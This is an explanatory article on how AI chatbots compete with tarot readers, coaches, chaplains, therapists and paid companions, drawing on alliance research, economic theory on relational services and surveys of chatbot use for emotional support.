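# AI in Tarot, Coaching, Pastoral Care, Counselling and Companionship

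## What tarot readers, coaches, chaplains, therapists and companions sell

Tarot readers, life coaches, chaplains, psychotherapists and paid companions earn a living by spending time with one person and talking about that person's life. Clients come to them about marriage, work, grief, faith or loneliness, and what they get is mostly words. Since late 2022, general-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which write fluent answers to whatever a user types, have offered similar words at any hour for almost no money. Whether a chatbot can replace the human provider depends on what the client was paying for, which differs among the five trades more than their similarities suggest.

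### A session of each

A tarot deck has 78 illustrated cards: 22 trumps, the Major Arcana, and 56 suit cards, the Minor Arcana. Renaissance Italians played a card game with it, and it became common only from the eighteenth century as a tool of divination, the practice of seeking insight into a question from a random procedure. In the standard reading described in *Interpretive Cultures* (Prock, Epstein and colleagues, 2026), the querent, the person who has come for the reading, first asks a question, such as "Should I leave my job?" Someone then shuffles, often while concentrating on the question, and the reader lays out the cards in a spread, a pattern in which each position has its own meaning. A spread may be a single card. A common one has three cards, for past, present and future, and the Celtic Cross uses ten.

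The reader then interprets the cards. Suppose the querent with the job question draws the Tower, the Magician and the Eight of Cups, which by convention stand for upheaval, resourcefulness and walking away from something. The reader might suggest that a reorganisation last year shook the querent's trust, that their current job wastes their abilities, and that part of them has already left. The same cards in the opposite order would make a different story. The querent also supplies much of the story. If they say there was no reorganisation but there was a divorce, the reader starts again from the divorce.

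In interpretive work, the practitioner tells a client what cards, events or feelings mean for the client's own question. Prock and colleagues point out that in tarot, the shuffle deliberately cuts any causal link between the question and the cards. A therapist works from the client's account of the trouble, which is causally connected to it, so two attentive therapists should agree at least in part. Two tarot readers looking at the same spread have much less reason to agree, and any fit the client finds between the cards and the question must come from the tradition, the reader and the client.

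Thumbtack's *How much will your tarot card reading cost?*, a price guide from an American marketplace for local services, gives a national average of $109 a reading and a usual range of $73 to $162. One Houston reader on its list charges $19.99 for 20 minutes, and a Los Angeles reader charges $200 for an hour. No training is compulsory, and beginners learn from books, tutorials and mentors. Religion Watch's *Occult practitioners build their brands on the Internet, with some struggles* (2018) summarises research by the sociologist Karen Gregory, who found that the internet had helped turn a face-to-face practice that people fitted around a job into a form of self-employment, and that many women took it up commercially because they lacked other work.

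A coaching session has more of an agenda. *Coaching at Scale* (Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues, 2022) describes coaching as a structured one-to-one conversation that aims at lasting change and centres on goals. A client who brought the job question to a coach would probably leave with a specific goal, such as sending three applications by the end of the month. The next session would open with whether the client had sent them, and if not, coach and client would change the plan or the goal. Executive coaches, who work with managers, charged an average of about $300 an hour in the United States and $100 in South Africa, according to 2021 figures. Life coaches for private clients often charge less. Anyone may use the title of coach, though trade bodies offer credentials. The International Coaching Federation's entry-level credential requires 60 hours of training and 100 hours of practice.

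Chaplains give spiritual care, also called pastoral care, which is support with grief, doubt and meaning for religious and non-religious people. They work in hospitals, hospices, armies and universities. According to *Chaplains' Reflections on the Design and Usage of AI for Conversational Care* (Wester, Cox and colleagues, 2026), their methods include active listening, reflective questions and prayer, and they aim to keep someone company through suffering without trying to fix them. A student whose father has died might spend an hour telling stories about him while the chaplain says very little. The chaplain makes no diagnosis, and the conversation often has no fixed end. People usually pay nothing, because a university, hospital or church pays the chaplain's salary. To become board certified, an American hospital chaplain normally needs a graduate degree in theology and about 1,600 hours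 of supervised clinical training.

Psychotherapy treats mental health problems and difficulties in life. It overlaps so much with counselling that the two words are often used interchangeably. Sessions are usually weekly and last about 50 minutes. Americans who pay out of pocket commonly spend $100 to $200 per session. Therapists need a postgraduate degree, supervised practice and, in many countries, a licence.

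*The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) includes part of a real fifth session, with identifying details changed. The client, in treatment for generalised anxiety, calls the therapist the expert and asks what to do. The therapist declines to say. They had agreed that the client would keep a diary of situations and worrying thoughts, which the client finds silly. The therapist asks what is silly about it, and a few exchanges later the client is talking about having been a long-haired motorcyclist before marriage, a "wild dog" the client is now a little afraid of. After a ten-second pause the therapist asks whether the client's wife is reading the diary. By this point the therapist has found out why the client is avoiding the task while offering very little interpretation, whereas a tarot reader would already have given one.

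Companions mainly sell their time. Home-care agencies send them, often after only a short induction, to sit, eat and walk with older people for roughly $30 an hour in the United States. Other companions also sell flirtation or sex. Shoji Morimoto, a Tokyo man who hires himself out to do nothing, has charged 10,000 yen a booking to sit across a table from a client or see someone off at a station.

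### Four things in one fee

The fee may cover the interpretation, such as an account of what the Magician has to do with the querent's job. Card meanings and horoscopes are free online, but Kaidong Yu, a marketing researcher at City University of Macau interviewed in *Gen Z can't control the future* (Sataua, 2026), says people pay for interpretation rather than information. They want to know what the cards mean "for me, in my situation, right now". A chatbot can answer a question in that form, so interpretation looks like the part of the trade most exposed to AI.

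Yu also mentions "the feeling of being heard", which is a separate thing that people pay for. One participant in Yu's research said that tarot gave no answer but still helped them think through their options. Chaplaincy consists largely of listening and helping people think. Earlier research that Wester and colleagues cite found that people go to a chaplain to be seen, heard and acknowledged, and to have a sparring partner.

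Some clients want a person who remembers them and comes back. Incandescent Tarot's *tarot readings & ongoing mentorship* lists three one-hour readings for $330, or $110 each, and a mentorship with one hour-long session a month for $175 a month, with a three-month commitment. The mentorship client therefore pays roughly $65 a month for the check-ins and exercises between sessions. Other readers provide this contact for free and regret it. *告別過勞 身心靈產業導入 AI 數位分身 客群增長逾30%* (孟, 2026), a Taiwanese article that promotes software to fortune tellers, quotes a complaint about a client who texts further questions for days after a 90-minute reading, and about anxious messages at two in the morning.

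Finally, the client may be paying for accountability, meaning an identifiable party who owes them a duty and can face sanctions for breaking it. The trades differ most on this point. A therapist can lose the right to practise, and a chaplain answers to an employer and often to a church. Tarot readers often disclaim this duty in writing. The booking page of Pensight's *90 Minute Tarot Reading* makes clients "100% responsible" for their choices, and Julie Hurley's *Tarot Reading* carries a notice that readings are for entertainment only and all sales are final. A reader still has a reputation to lose, but a tarot client who moves to a chatbot gives up much less protection than a therapy client who does the same.

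A human provider delivers several of these things in the same hour, so it is impossible to tell from the hourly price how much each contributes. Software can supply some without the others, so researchers can test them separately.

### Working alliance

Psychotherapy researchers have been trying to measure the relationship separately from technique since the 1970s. Their main concept is the working alliance, which the psychologist Edward Bordin divided into three parts: agreement between client and therapist on the goals of therapy, agreement on its tasks, and the bond between them. Clients fill in questionnaires, rating how much they agree with statements such as "My therapist and I respect each other". In the session above, the argument over the diary is about a task, and the client's willingness to bring up the wild dog is probably partly due to the bond.

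Flückiger and colleagues pooled 295 studies covering more than 30,000 patients and found a correlation of .278 between the therapist-patient alliance and outcome, with a 95% confidence interval of .256 to .299. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so the alliance accounts for about 8% of the differences in how patients fare. This is still the broadest estimate for face-to-face therapy, and it is almost the same as the 2011 figure. Results vary widely between studies, and about 2% of them found a negative relation.

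The relation may be weaker online. Flückiger and colleagues found almost the same correlation, .275, in 23 samples of people who had therapy by internet, video or phone, but *Alliance in internet-based interventions* (2026), with 40 samples and 2,864 participants, reports .21. In that paper, agreement on tasks correlates with outcome at .25, agreement on goals at .19, and the bond at only .12. If that pattern holds, a shared plan predicts outcome in online treatment better than warmth, which seems hardest for software to supply. Alternatively, clients of online programmes may form only weak bonds, which would leave little variation to correlate with recovery.

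None of these figures proves that a good alliance makes people better. A patient who has started sleeping again is likely to think well of the therapist, so recovery could be improving the alliance. The correlation is higher when researchers measure the alliance late in treatment (.30) than in the first five sessions (.22), which fits this explanation, although measurements taken close together usually correlate more strongly anyway. Flückiger and colleagues also note that the trust, social support and capacity for attachment patients bring to therapy may affect the alliance, and these could help them recover with any therapist. Researchers can't ethically settle the question with an experiment, because they would have to assign some patients to a bad relationship.

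The indirect evidence favours some causal role for alliance. Across 66 studies, Flückiger and colleagues found that the correlation between alliance and outcome fell only from .25 to .22 after adjusting for factors such as severity at intake and early improvement. *Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden* summarises an analysis of individual patients' data over the first seven sessions, in which better alliance was associated with lower symptoms and vice versa. Influence most likely runs both ways. But these studies compare stronger alliances with weaker ones, usually with a human therapist or guide involved, so they cannot show whether an alliance with a program would have the same effect.

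### From ELIZA to digital doubles

People confided in software long before today's chatbots. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a therapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who reflected clients' statements back to them. The program looked for a keyword in each sentence and used a rule to turn the user's words into a question. If it found no keyword, it gave a stock reply, such as a request to go on. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can plausibly claim to know nothing about the world. He later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him write the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. The same year, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and colleagues suggested that a computer system could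 treat several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum was appalled and argued against such uses for the rest of his career.

Several types of product now compete with the five trades. General chatbots such as ChatGPT take whatever role the user gives them. Whan, a Thai woman interviewed by The Guardian Weekly, normally books her fortune teller months ahead and pays 599 baht (about $18) for an hour. She asked ChatGPT to read her birth chart, then her face from a photograph, and then to judge her compatibility with her boyfriend. Religion News Service's *How tarot readers are using AI* (2026) cautions that AI often has little information about the person's history, although many chatbots can now store details from earlier conversations.

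Therapy and coaching apps are narrower. Many follow a set method such as cognitive behavioural therapy, which trains people to notice and question their own thoughts, and the older apps work from scripts. Vici, the chatbot coach that Terblanche and colleagues tested, was an expert system that could help only with goals.

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for an ongoing personal relationship, such as friendship or romance. Researchers have studied Replika the most, and some of its users describe it as a friend. EVA AI sells romantic partners and, according to TechRadar's *When AI dating goes wrong*, has hired an "AI Companionship Therapist".

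Divination and prayer apps give a language model a spiritual persona. Bored Panda's *From Tarot Readings To Psychic Chatbots, AI-Powered Fortune-Telling Is On The Rise* (2026) describes apps that offer personal readings about love and luck. Dazed's *Can AI gurus answer our most burning spiritual questions?* (2026) covers fake monks and a glamorised Jesus.

A newer type of product imitates a real practitioner. Vargas (2026), in *AI has come for the psychics’ jobs and they are not happy about it*, reports that some psychics now advertise AI-free readings, while others have been invited to train digital doubles that serve clients when the psychic is offline, in return for a share of the revenue. The Taiwanese software similarly transcribes the first reading and combines the transcript with the teacher's own material. The client can then pay for a monthly subscription to an imitation that uses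 the teacher's name and answers in the teacher's tone, though the teacher may never see the advice it gives.

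## Economic theory on services where the person is part of the product

In *What will be scarce?*, University of Chicago economist Alex Imas predicts that in a large part of the economy, people will spend more of their money on other people as machines get better at producing things. Imas lists therapists, clergy and spiritual guides among the workers who should benefit. The more obvious forecast is that teachers will lose work, because many clients will subscribe to an imitation of a teacher if it costs less than an hour with the real one. Fortune (2026) covered Imas's argument in April 2026.

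The essay opens with Starbucks. Making coffee is easy to mechanise, and the company spent years automating its shops and cutting staff. It then decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop. Imas argues that it was a mistake because customers were paying partly for the barista.

### From cheap goods to expensive people

If AI makes most goods and routine services much cheaper, a household on the same wage can buy more, so its real income rises. People need only so much of some goods, such as food, so the household will spend more of the gain on things with a high income elasticity, meaning that spending on them rises strongly as people get richer. Imas argues that these include the "relational sector", services whose value is inseparable from the person providing them, so spending and jobs move there.

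Farming is the usual precedent. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and less than 2% do now, although Americans eat more today. Imas uses the 2022 American household spending survey as evidence of what richer people buy. The richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

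A second mechanism, now called Baumol's cost disease, works in the same direction. William Baumol and William Bowen described it in a 1965 paper on the performing arts. Musicians need as long to play a quartet as they did two centuries ago, but their employers must pay enough to stop them leaving for industries where productivity has grown. In an invented example, a therapist and a furniture maker each earn 20 an hour, and the furniture maker produces one chair an hour, so an hour of therapy costs the same as a chair. Better machines then let the furniture maker produce four chairs an hour, and both wages rise to 40. Ignoring the cost of the machines, a chair now costs 10 and an hour of therapy costs 40, or four chairs, although the therapist is doing the same work. Imas regards this as good news for workers, because a growing share of spending goes to the sector that is hard to automate.

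Baumol's mechanism works through prices. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, found that rising income mattered more. They fitted a model of demand to household data from the United States and India and to postwar data from 39 countries, dividing the economy into agriculture, manufacturing and services. In their model, the quantity of services people buy relative to manufactured goods is:

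ln(S/M) = a − σ ln(p_S/p_M) + (1 − σ)(ε_S − ε_M) ln Y

S and M are the two quantities, p_S and p_M their prices, Y an index of real income and a a constant. The parameter σ measures how readily people swap one for the other as relative prices change, and the two ε terms measure how strongly demand for each grows with income. If σ is below 1, people are reluctant to swap, so services take a larger share of spending when they become relatively more expensive, as Baumol described. The last term is the effect of income, which would shift spending even if relative prices stayed the same.

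Imas reports that income effects account for over 75% of the observed change. In their June 2020 manuscript, Comin and colleagues gave a slightly lower figure of over 73%, which covers only the movement of employment between sectors that their model predicts. The result also depends on the model. Timo Boppart, using American data and a different form of demand, found that income and prices contributed about equally.

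Even if the 73% figure is right, it is hard to apply to a therapist. Services include banks and shops as well as counselling, and when Comin and colleagues divided the sectors more finely, they found that income elasticity varied substantially within services. A larger problem is that σ between services and manufactured goods describes how people substitute between things like haircuts and cars, whereas people can turn to either a therapist or a chatbot with the same worry on the same evening. σ between therapists and chatbots could therefore easily be above 1. In that case a cheaper chatbot reduces the therapist's share of spending, and rising incomes would have to outweigh that loss.

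Philip Trammell, an economist whose work Imas discusses, raised another objection in a comment on the essay. Rich people have probably spent more than poor people on human performers since the Dark Ages, and we are hundreds of times richer than people were then, yet human performers' share of spending is still about zero. Trammell attributes this to technology, which keeps supplying new things to want. If so, what billionaires buy today is a poor guide to what ordinary people will buy when they are as rich, because there will be other things on sale. Imas's claim is modest enough to withstand part of this objection. Imas says that labour's total share of income may fall and that the argument works best in rich countries, but that human-provided services should remain a substantial part of the economy.

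*AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, gives examples of jobs that survived automation and jobs that were lost to it. Restaurants have had tablets that take orders and payment for over a decade, and the United States still has 1.9 million waiters. The player piano dates from 1895, and hotels still hire pianists. But cinemas dropped their musicians when sound film arrived, and one reader pointed out that the number of working musicians per head has roughly halved since 1900. People still pay for live music, but they mostly listen to recordings.

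### What the exclusivity experiments measured

Imas argues that demand for human-made things should keep growing when demand for food does not, because of rivalry. People want some things more because others want them and can't have them, and this desire is hard to satisfy because it is comparative. *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023) models what a person will pay for an object as their own enjoyment of it plus a term that grows with how much more somebody who can't have it would have enjoyed it.

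In their first experiment, 118 people could buy a T-shirt designed for the study. In some sessions the experimenter rolled a die in front of everyone to decide who would lose the chance to buy. The median offer from those who remained was $5, compared with $2.50 in sessions with no exclusion. Imas cites this doubling, though the average offer rose by only about half. In a later online experiment, 100 people stated what they would pay for an art print if everyone could buy it, and what they would pay if a random 40 of them could not. The median rose from $4 to $6 with exclusion.

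A third experiment tested the reason for the premium. Offers rose with the number of people at risk of exclusion when participants knew that those people wanted the print at least as much as they did, but not when they knew the others wanted it less. Not everyone shares this motive. Among participants who knew the others wanted the print at least as much, 51% offered more as exclusion increased, 29% offered the same and 20% offered less.

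The link to AI comes from newer work by Graelin Mandel and Imas, in which people bid for physical art prints that they believed were either the only copy or one of many. According to Imas, being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made work and 21% to the value of AI-generated work. Mandel and Imas think buyers see anything made with AI as something the AI could always make again.

Other studies of creative work found a smaller or less consistent penalty for AI. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people a short story labelled as written by a human or by AI. Readers rated the AI-labelled story lower but spent as long reading it and were willing to pay just as much to finish it. In research described by Columbia Business School, people valued AI-labelled art 62% less than human-labelled art, but they rated the human-labelled art higher only when they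 saw the two side by side, a comparison most chatbot clients never make.

### From art prints to therapists

None of these experiments involved a confidant, and it isn't obvious that clients value one for being exclusive. A widow who talks to a chaplain gains nothing from knowing that the patient next door wanted the chaplain and couldn't have one, and many clergy would be ashamed of the idea. A coach with a long waiting list might benefit a little from rivalry among executives, and a celebrity psychic probably does. For most counsel, the premium that Imas and Madarász measured doesn't seem to be the relevant one.

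Imas also gives another, more plausible reason for putting therapists and clergy on the list: their judgement, attention, memory, warmth or presence is part of what the client values. A therapist's attention is scarce because the therapist can't give the same hour to anyone else, and a client may value that attention without wanting others to go without it. The T-shirt and art-print experiments don't test this reason, and they can't show that attention has the high income elasticity the argument needs. A session also takes up an hour of the client's time, and someone who earns twice as much doesn't have twice as much free time. Chaplaincy fits the model even less well, because demand for chaplains depends on the budgets and convictions of the institutions that employ them.

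*Gender differences in preferences for mental health apps in the general population* (Jagemann, Stegemann and colleagues, 2024) reports a more direct test. In 2023 the researchers showed 2,108 German adults 20 sets of three hypothetical treatments and asked them to pick one from each set, or none. The treatments differed in provider (a psychotherapist or AI), monthly cost (nothing, €35 or €120), content and how quickly feedback came. The researchers calculated from these choices that cost accounted for 55% of the decision and the provider for 31%. Only about 8% of participants preferred AI to a therapist as the provider.

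That 8% does not take price into account. For women, the average scores add up to 68 for a therapist at €35 a month, 39 for free AI and −46 for a therapist at €120. For men, they add up to 59, 50 and −55. So both groups on average prefer a therapist at €35 to free AI, and free AI to a therapist at €120. If the score falls in a straight line between those two prices, the average preference switches to free AI at about €57 a month for women and €42 for men. This is a rough calculation from hypothetical choices made in 2023, and the weight on cost partly reflects the range of prices in the survey. Still, both amounts are well below the $100 to $200 that Americans commonly pay for a single session, which suggests that people can strongly prefer a human but be willing to pay only a modest amount for one.

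### Three clients and a chatbot

The effect of a cheap substitute depends on how much clients differ in what they will pay for a human's attention. In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Carla each value the content of a session, its interpretation and advice, at 60, and a human's attention at 10, 60 and 150 respectively. A human session costs 100. A chatbot session costs 20 and provides 80% of the content, worth 48, but no human attention. Each client picks the option with the higher value after subtracting its price, or neither if both would leave a loss.

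| Client | Value of content | Value of human attention | Gain from human session at 100 | Gain from chatbot at 20 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 10 | −30 | 28 | Chatbot |
| Ben | 60 | 60 | 20 | 28 | Chatbot |
| Carla | 60 | 150 | 110 | 28 | Human |

Before the chatbot existed, Ben and Carla saw the practitioner, who earned 200, and Ana saw nobody. Once it was available, Ana started using it, Ben switched to it, and Carla stayed with the practitioner. All three then got some help, but the practitioner earned 100. A survey of chatbot users would count Ana and Ben, but only Ben had left a human practitioner.

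Ben's gain from a human session is 120 minus its price, so Ben goes back to the practitioner if the price falls below 92. At 91 the practitioner sees Ben and Carla and earns 182. At 181 Carla still gains slightly more from the practitioner than from the chatbot, so the practitioner could instead charge that and earn 181 from one session, nearly the same income for half the hours. If no rival practitioner undercuts the higher price, a cheap chatbot can make human sessions more expensive and leave fewer people having them.

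In general, a client stays with the human if the value of human attention, plus the value of any content the chatbot leaves out, exceeds the difference in price. For Ben, these values are 60 and 12, which total less than the price difference of 80. Rising income, as Imas describes it, would raise the 60. If Ben became richer and valued attention at more than 68, Ben would return at the old price of 100. A cheaper chatbot would have the opposite effect. If it were free and Ben still valued attention at 60, Ben would return only if the human's price fell below 72.

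The example treats each client's values as fixed, but *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people's preferences can change after they talk to an AI about their feelings.

### Imitated presence and real responsibility

The example also assumes that the chatbot supplies no attention. Many users would disagree. People have formed emotional bonds with Replika and Character.ai, where they talk to invented characters, and with Woebot, a therapy chatbot. *AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?* (2025), a study of university students and a nationally representative sample of adults, found that expected interpersonal and emotional benefits were the strongest predictors both of people's intention to use a therapist and of their intention to use generative AI. If a chatbot gave Carla about 55% of what a human's attention is worth to her, she would leave too. Demand depends on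 whether clients feel attended to, and a machine may be able to produce that feeling without attending to them.

McGurk and Khachaturov (2026) answer this objection in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*. They argue that buyers will pay a premium for work they can verify as human. They distinguish professional presence from companionship AI, which they say fills a gap where no human was available. A therapist's client, they say, buys the attention of a moral agent who chooses to give it and is professionally accountable. They concede that the argument is weaker for companionship, where users may accept a synthetic substitute.

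The accountability half of this reply is stronger than the half about attention. A therapist does choose to attend, but that keeps clients only if they care about it, and some clearly don't. Accountability doesn't depend on how the conversation feels. If Ben valued a therapist's accountability at more than 8, Ben would have stayed at 100. A tarot reader who disclaims responsibility can't offer Ben that accountability, so on this argument tarot readers and unaccredited coaches are more exposed than therapists or chaplains.

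McGurk and Khachaturov are also cautious about how many people a premium for human work would support. They expect the strongest demand to come from rich buyers and from institutions that need someone to be accountable, so the premium could be large per worker but support few workers. Care workers, who are disproportionately women, migrants and people on low incomes, might not receive the premium even where it exists, because platforms that control access to clients can take it. McGurk and Khachaturov also predict a stronger effect in some markets, where a higher price itself attracts buyers of human work, but no one has systematically documented it.

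### Advice that clients cannot judge

Ben's choice depends on knowing that the chatbot delivers 80% of the content, which Ben can't know in practice. Economists call a service a credence good when the buyer can't judge its quality even after using it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973. Car repairs are a standard example, since the driver can't tell whether the old part needed replacing. Personal advice is even harder to check. Someone who leaves a job on a coach's advice can't see what would have happened if they had stayed, and someone who feels better after six months of therapy might have felt better anyway.

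Clients therefore judge by what they can see, such as fluency, warmth, confidence and whether the answer seems to fit. Chatbots produce all of these easily, so clients may overestimate them. If the chatbot delivered 40% of the content but Ben believed it delivered 80%, Ben would still switch, gaining 4 instead of the 20 from the human, and would never find out. Bad human practitioners benefit from the same problem, since a therapist whose clients like the sessions but don't improve can stay in business for decades.

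When buyers cannot judge quality themselves, a paid third party sometimes checks it for them. McGurk and Khachaturov draw on Darby and Karni's work for three conditions for formal certification: a large gap between the quality sellers claim and the quality buyers can verify, a market big enough to cover the fixed cost of certifying, and buyers who can coordinate. Psychotherapy has licences. Tarot also has a gap between claimed and verifiable quality, but most clients pay for an occasional reading and have no organisation to act for them, which may be one reason readers rely on reviews and personal recommendation.

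With AI, clients also can't verify whether a human wrote the words. A querent who buys a reading by text message can't tell whether the reader interpreted the cards or pasted them into ChatGPT. Suppose, for illustration, that a human reading is worth 100 to the querent and a generated one 20, and that half the readings on sale are generated. A buyer who can't tell them apart will offer about 60. Readers who need 80 for their time will quit, so a larger share of readings will be generated and the next buyer will offer less. A label such as "AI-free" helps only if readers lose something by using it falsely. Phone, video and face-to-face sessions are harder to fake, so honest readers have a reason to move towards them even if clients would have been happy with text.

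### When asking costs almost nothing

A tarot reading in America costs $109 on average, so people save readings for questions that matter. Suppose a person's five most pressing questions in a month are worth $120, $60, $30, $15 and $8 to them. At $100 a reading they ask one question, and at $20 they ask three. If readings are free, they ask all five and keep asking until an answer isn't worth the time it takes to read. At most one of the five would have gone to a human reader. The other four are new demand, so counting chatbot conversations greatly overstates how many sessions practitioners have lost.

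Extra questions might lead some clients to a human, if a month of small conversations with an AI persuades them that their problem is serious. In *Conversational AI or a human professional for mental health advice?*, a survey of Australian adults, participants said AI had the advantages of being free and instantly available. Of the 82 who chose their ideal future support, 43 wanted both AI and professionals, 22 wanted only professionals and 16 wanted only AI. The sample is small, but it suggests many people would use AI and professionals for different things.

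A fee also limits how often a client can ask the same question again. If half the cards in a deck would encourage a querent to leave their job, a querent who draws one card at a time from the full deck has about a 97% chance of getting an encouraging card within five draws. Five draws from a free chatbot take a few minutes, while five paid readings at the average price would cost $545. By the third paid reading, the reader would probably ask why the querent kept coming back.

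## Surveys and market records on who has switched

Few surveys of AI and emotional life ask whether chatbot users used to take their troubles to a person, so most can't show who has switched. Estimates of how many people take their troubles to a chatbot at all range from under 3% to over half, so they also need some care.

### How many people use a chatbot for support

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, surveyed a census-matched sample of 2,028 people. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. AISI counted companionship, emotional support and social interaction together, so the 33% presumably includes people who chatted to an assistant out of boredom as well as people who told it about a bereavement. eWeek's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy*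 (2025) reported that general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT accounted for nearly six in ten of these uses, so most of this activity would not appear in the accounts of therapy or companion apps.

A second British survey separated the uses that AISI combined. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, asked 2,002 adults in December 2025 how often they used chatbots for each of five purposes. One was personal and emotional support, such as talking through relationship problems or getting help with important decisions. Among people who used a chatbot at least weekly, 12% used one for this purpose very often and 19% occasionally.

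Those two figures make up the 31% in the press release, Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026). A single survey does not support the word "increasingly". The 31% is also a share of weekly users, who were about 68% of the sample, so it is roughly 21% of all respondents. The sample leaned towards people who like technology. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, a website where people take studies for money. Of their participants, 59% had a degree and 93% had used a chatbot, whereas only 58% of people in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC had used one. Ipsos put weekly use at 35%. If the 31% holds for those weekly users, about 11% of British adults use chatbots for personal support at least occasionally. AISI helped to fund Enock and Margetts's survey too, though the funders had no role in its design or analysis.

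That 11% is close to the best American figure, which comes from Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation. Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, so it doesn't depend on people who sign up for online surveys. In February 2026 it asked Americans whether they ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice. The Next Web (2026) reported that 10% did, and that 4% used them for companionship. Use for emotional support falls with age, from 20% of adults under 30 to 13% of those aged 30 to 49, 4% of those aged 50 to 64 and 2% of the over-65s, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

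Other American surveys from the same few months found several times as many users. In a George Mason University survey of 507 adults, summarised in Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress*, 53.6% reported using AI for help with stress, anxiety or other mental health needs, which could include someone who had once asked ChatGPT for a breathing exercise. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* found that 35% of 1,805 adults from a commercial online panel used AI for mental health support in a typical week, but the sample excluded people over 49, who hardly use it.

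The gap is widest for teenagers. A survey for the Youth Endowment Fund, a British charity, found that one in four had turned to chatbots for mental health support, according to eWeek. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports that University of Oxford researchers found 2.7%, or 662 of 24,132 students at English schools and colleges in early 2025. The Oxford students chose from a list that ranged from websites to clinical services, and a 14-year-old who had complained to ChatGPT about a friend might well not think of that as mental health support. Nearly 8,000 students stopped before reaching the question and may have differed from those who continued.

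| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 2,028 UK adults | Companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year | 33% |
| Enock and Margetts | 2,002 UK adults | Personal and emotional support, at least occasionally | 31% of weekly users, about 21% of the sample |
| Pew Research Center | US adults, random panel | Emotional support or advice, ever | 10% |
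| *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* | 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49 | Mental health support in a typical week | 35% |
| Open Minds | 507 US adults | Managing stress, anxiety or other mental health needs | 54% |
| Dolan | 24,132 English students | Chatbot chosen from a list of mental health support, past year | 2.7% |

Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, collected published estimates ranging from 3% to 70% of AI users and settled on 27%, but warned that the studies define use too differently for a firm figure. Since a bit more than half of adults use generative AI, 27% of users would be about 15% of all adults. On this evidence, probably one adult in ten, perhaps one in six, uses a chatbot for what a counsellor would recognise as emotional support, and the share is probably at least twice as high among people in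 their twenties.

### Why chat logs show so much less

Companies that run chatbots can count conversations instead of asking people. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) notes Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude were "affective", a category that covers emotional support, advice and companionship. Either the company or the survey respondents seem to be wrong by a factor of ten.

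The figures differ mostly because some count people and others count conversations. If 100 people each start 200 conversations a year, they start 20,000 in all. Suppose 25 of them bring the chatbot something emotional six times in the year, and another eight do so once a week. That makes 33 people, which matches AISI's figure of a third, but only 566 conversations, or 2.8% of the total.

The example doesn't account for AISI's finding that 4% of people use AI for emotional purposes every day. If four of the eight weekly users had an emotional conversation daily, the total would rise to 1,818 conversations, or 9%, three times Anthropic's figure. People may overstate how often they do this, and someone who returns to the same thread every night may appear in the logs as having one long conversation. Daily users may also prefer other products. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis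 and colleagues, 2026) found that 81% of American AI users used ChatGPT and 19% used Claude, and Claude's logs don't include conversations on Replika or Character.ai.

Logs can also produce very high figures when researchers count people. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) studied users of AI companions and found that 93% of those who donated their chat histories had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship. Many participants had not named companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot, but nearly half of those still described the relationship in companionship terms. People who donate their chats are an unusual group, but the finding suggests that surveys can undercount use as well as overcount it.

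Neither kind of count shows much about change over time, but counts of forum posts give a rough idea. Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy grew from 0.7% to 3.0% of the posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum, according to *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026). People post about what seems new or contentious, so this share reflects interest at least as much as use.

Counting people is the better way to estimate how many clients a practitioner might lose, while counting conversations better measures the hours of attention that chatbots now supply. A practitioner's income depends on both, and the 3% figure is not reassuring for a therapist if those conversations come from the people who would otherwise have booked.

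### Pastors, friends and fortune tellers

Barna, an American research firm that studies religion, asked 1,514 US adults online in November 2025 whether spiritual advice from AI "is as trustworthy as advice from a pastor". *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (Barna, 2026) reports that 30% agreed, as did 34% of practising Christians, 39% of Gen Z and 44% of millennials. Barna ran the research with Gloo, which Word In Black (2026) describes as a faith-tech company. Gloo has a commercial reason to want churches thinking about AI.

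The wording matters more than the sponsor. The 30% combines people who agreed strongly with people who agreed "somewhat", as Christianity Daily reported. A bigger problem is that a person who trusts neither pastors nor chatbots can truthfully agree that the two are equally trustworthy. Many of the 27% of non-Christians who agreed may have meant this. It's a poor explanation for practising Christians, but they also use AI more. Barna found that 44% of them use it often or very often in their personal lives, compared with 31% of all adults. Enock and Margetts found that regular use was by far the strongest predictor of trusting what chatbots say, so part of the apparent effect of faith may be an effect of familiarity.

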